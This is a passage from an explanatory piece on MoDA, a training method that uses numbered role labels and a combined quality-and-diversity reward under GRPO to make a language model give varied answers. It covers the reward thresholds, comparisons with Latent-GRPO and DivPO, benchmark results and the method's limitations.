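The method also needs a list of valid answers or a program to check them. Replacing either with a faulty reward model would not restore good solutions. Under r₁, the reward that peaks in the middle of the obstacle, the highest-scoring set would contain three slightly different collisions.

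### Giving each mode a label

MoDA, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces, trains one model to answer differently depending on a numbered label in its instructions. The labels have no meaning at first. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers each prompt under six labels, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
2. A reward model scores the six answers. It also scores five answers from the untrained model, which determine a quality threshold for that prompt.
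3. Each answer above the threshold gets a diversity score of (1 − s)/2, where s is its cosine similarity to the closest of the other five answers.
4. The reward combines the quality and diversity scores and subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language, or faulty formatting.
5. GRPO compares the six rewards and updates the model.

Suppose five answers call time a river and have the same embedding, while a sixth calls it a thief and has a perpendicular embedding. The first five get a diversity score of 0 and the sixth gets 0.5. Latent-GRPO, which rewards closeness to the center of a group, would instead favor the five river answers.

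The threshold is the untrained model's lowest score plus α times the gap between its highest and average scores. This α is a setting unrelated to typicality. If the lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 4 and 5 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. An answer could then score well below the model's average and still earn a reward for being different, though the separate quality reward would favor better answers.

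The paper takes its title from a test in which a Qwen3-8B model named a shade of blue 100 times. It gave 40 different shades after training with MoDA, compared with 18 before. On the wider tests, training with MoDA gave an embedding spread of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best model trained with DivPO, which applies DPO to answers that are both good and unusual. This measure favors MoDA because MoDA's reward includes embedding distance, so the count of shades is more independent evidence.

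Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points over the untrained model, so the variety did not reduce general ability. The method does need a good reward model. It also takes more computing, because the model must generate six answers to each prompt in training, and again in use if someone wants the full range.

If the reward model gives a high score to a blend of two good answers, the blend can pass the threshold. It may then earn extra credit for being far from the other answers, as with density-aware scaling.

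About a quarter of the chatbot queries that Jiang and colleagues sorted have one right answer. An application using MoDA can leave out the label for such questions and get a single ordinary response, but someone still has to decide which questions have more than one acceptable answer. A request for Einstein's birthday clearly needs no label, but a medical question may seem to have one answer when the symptoms fit three diagnoses.
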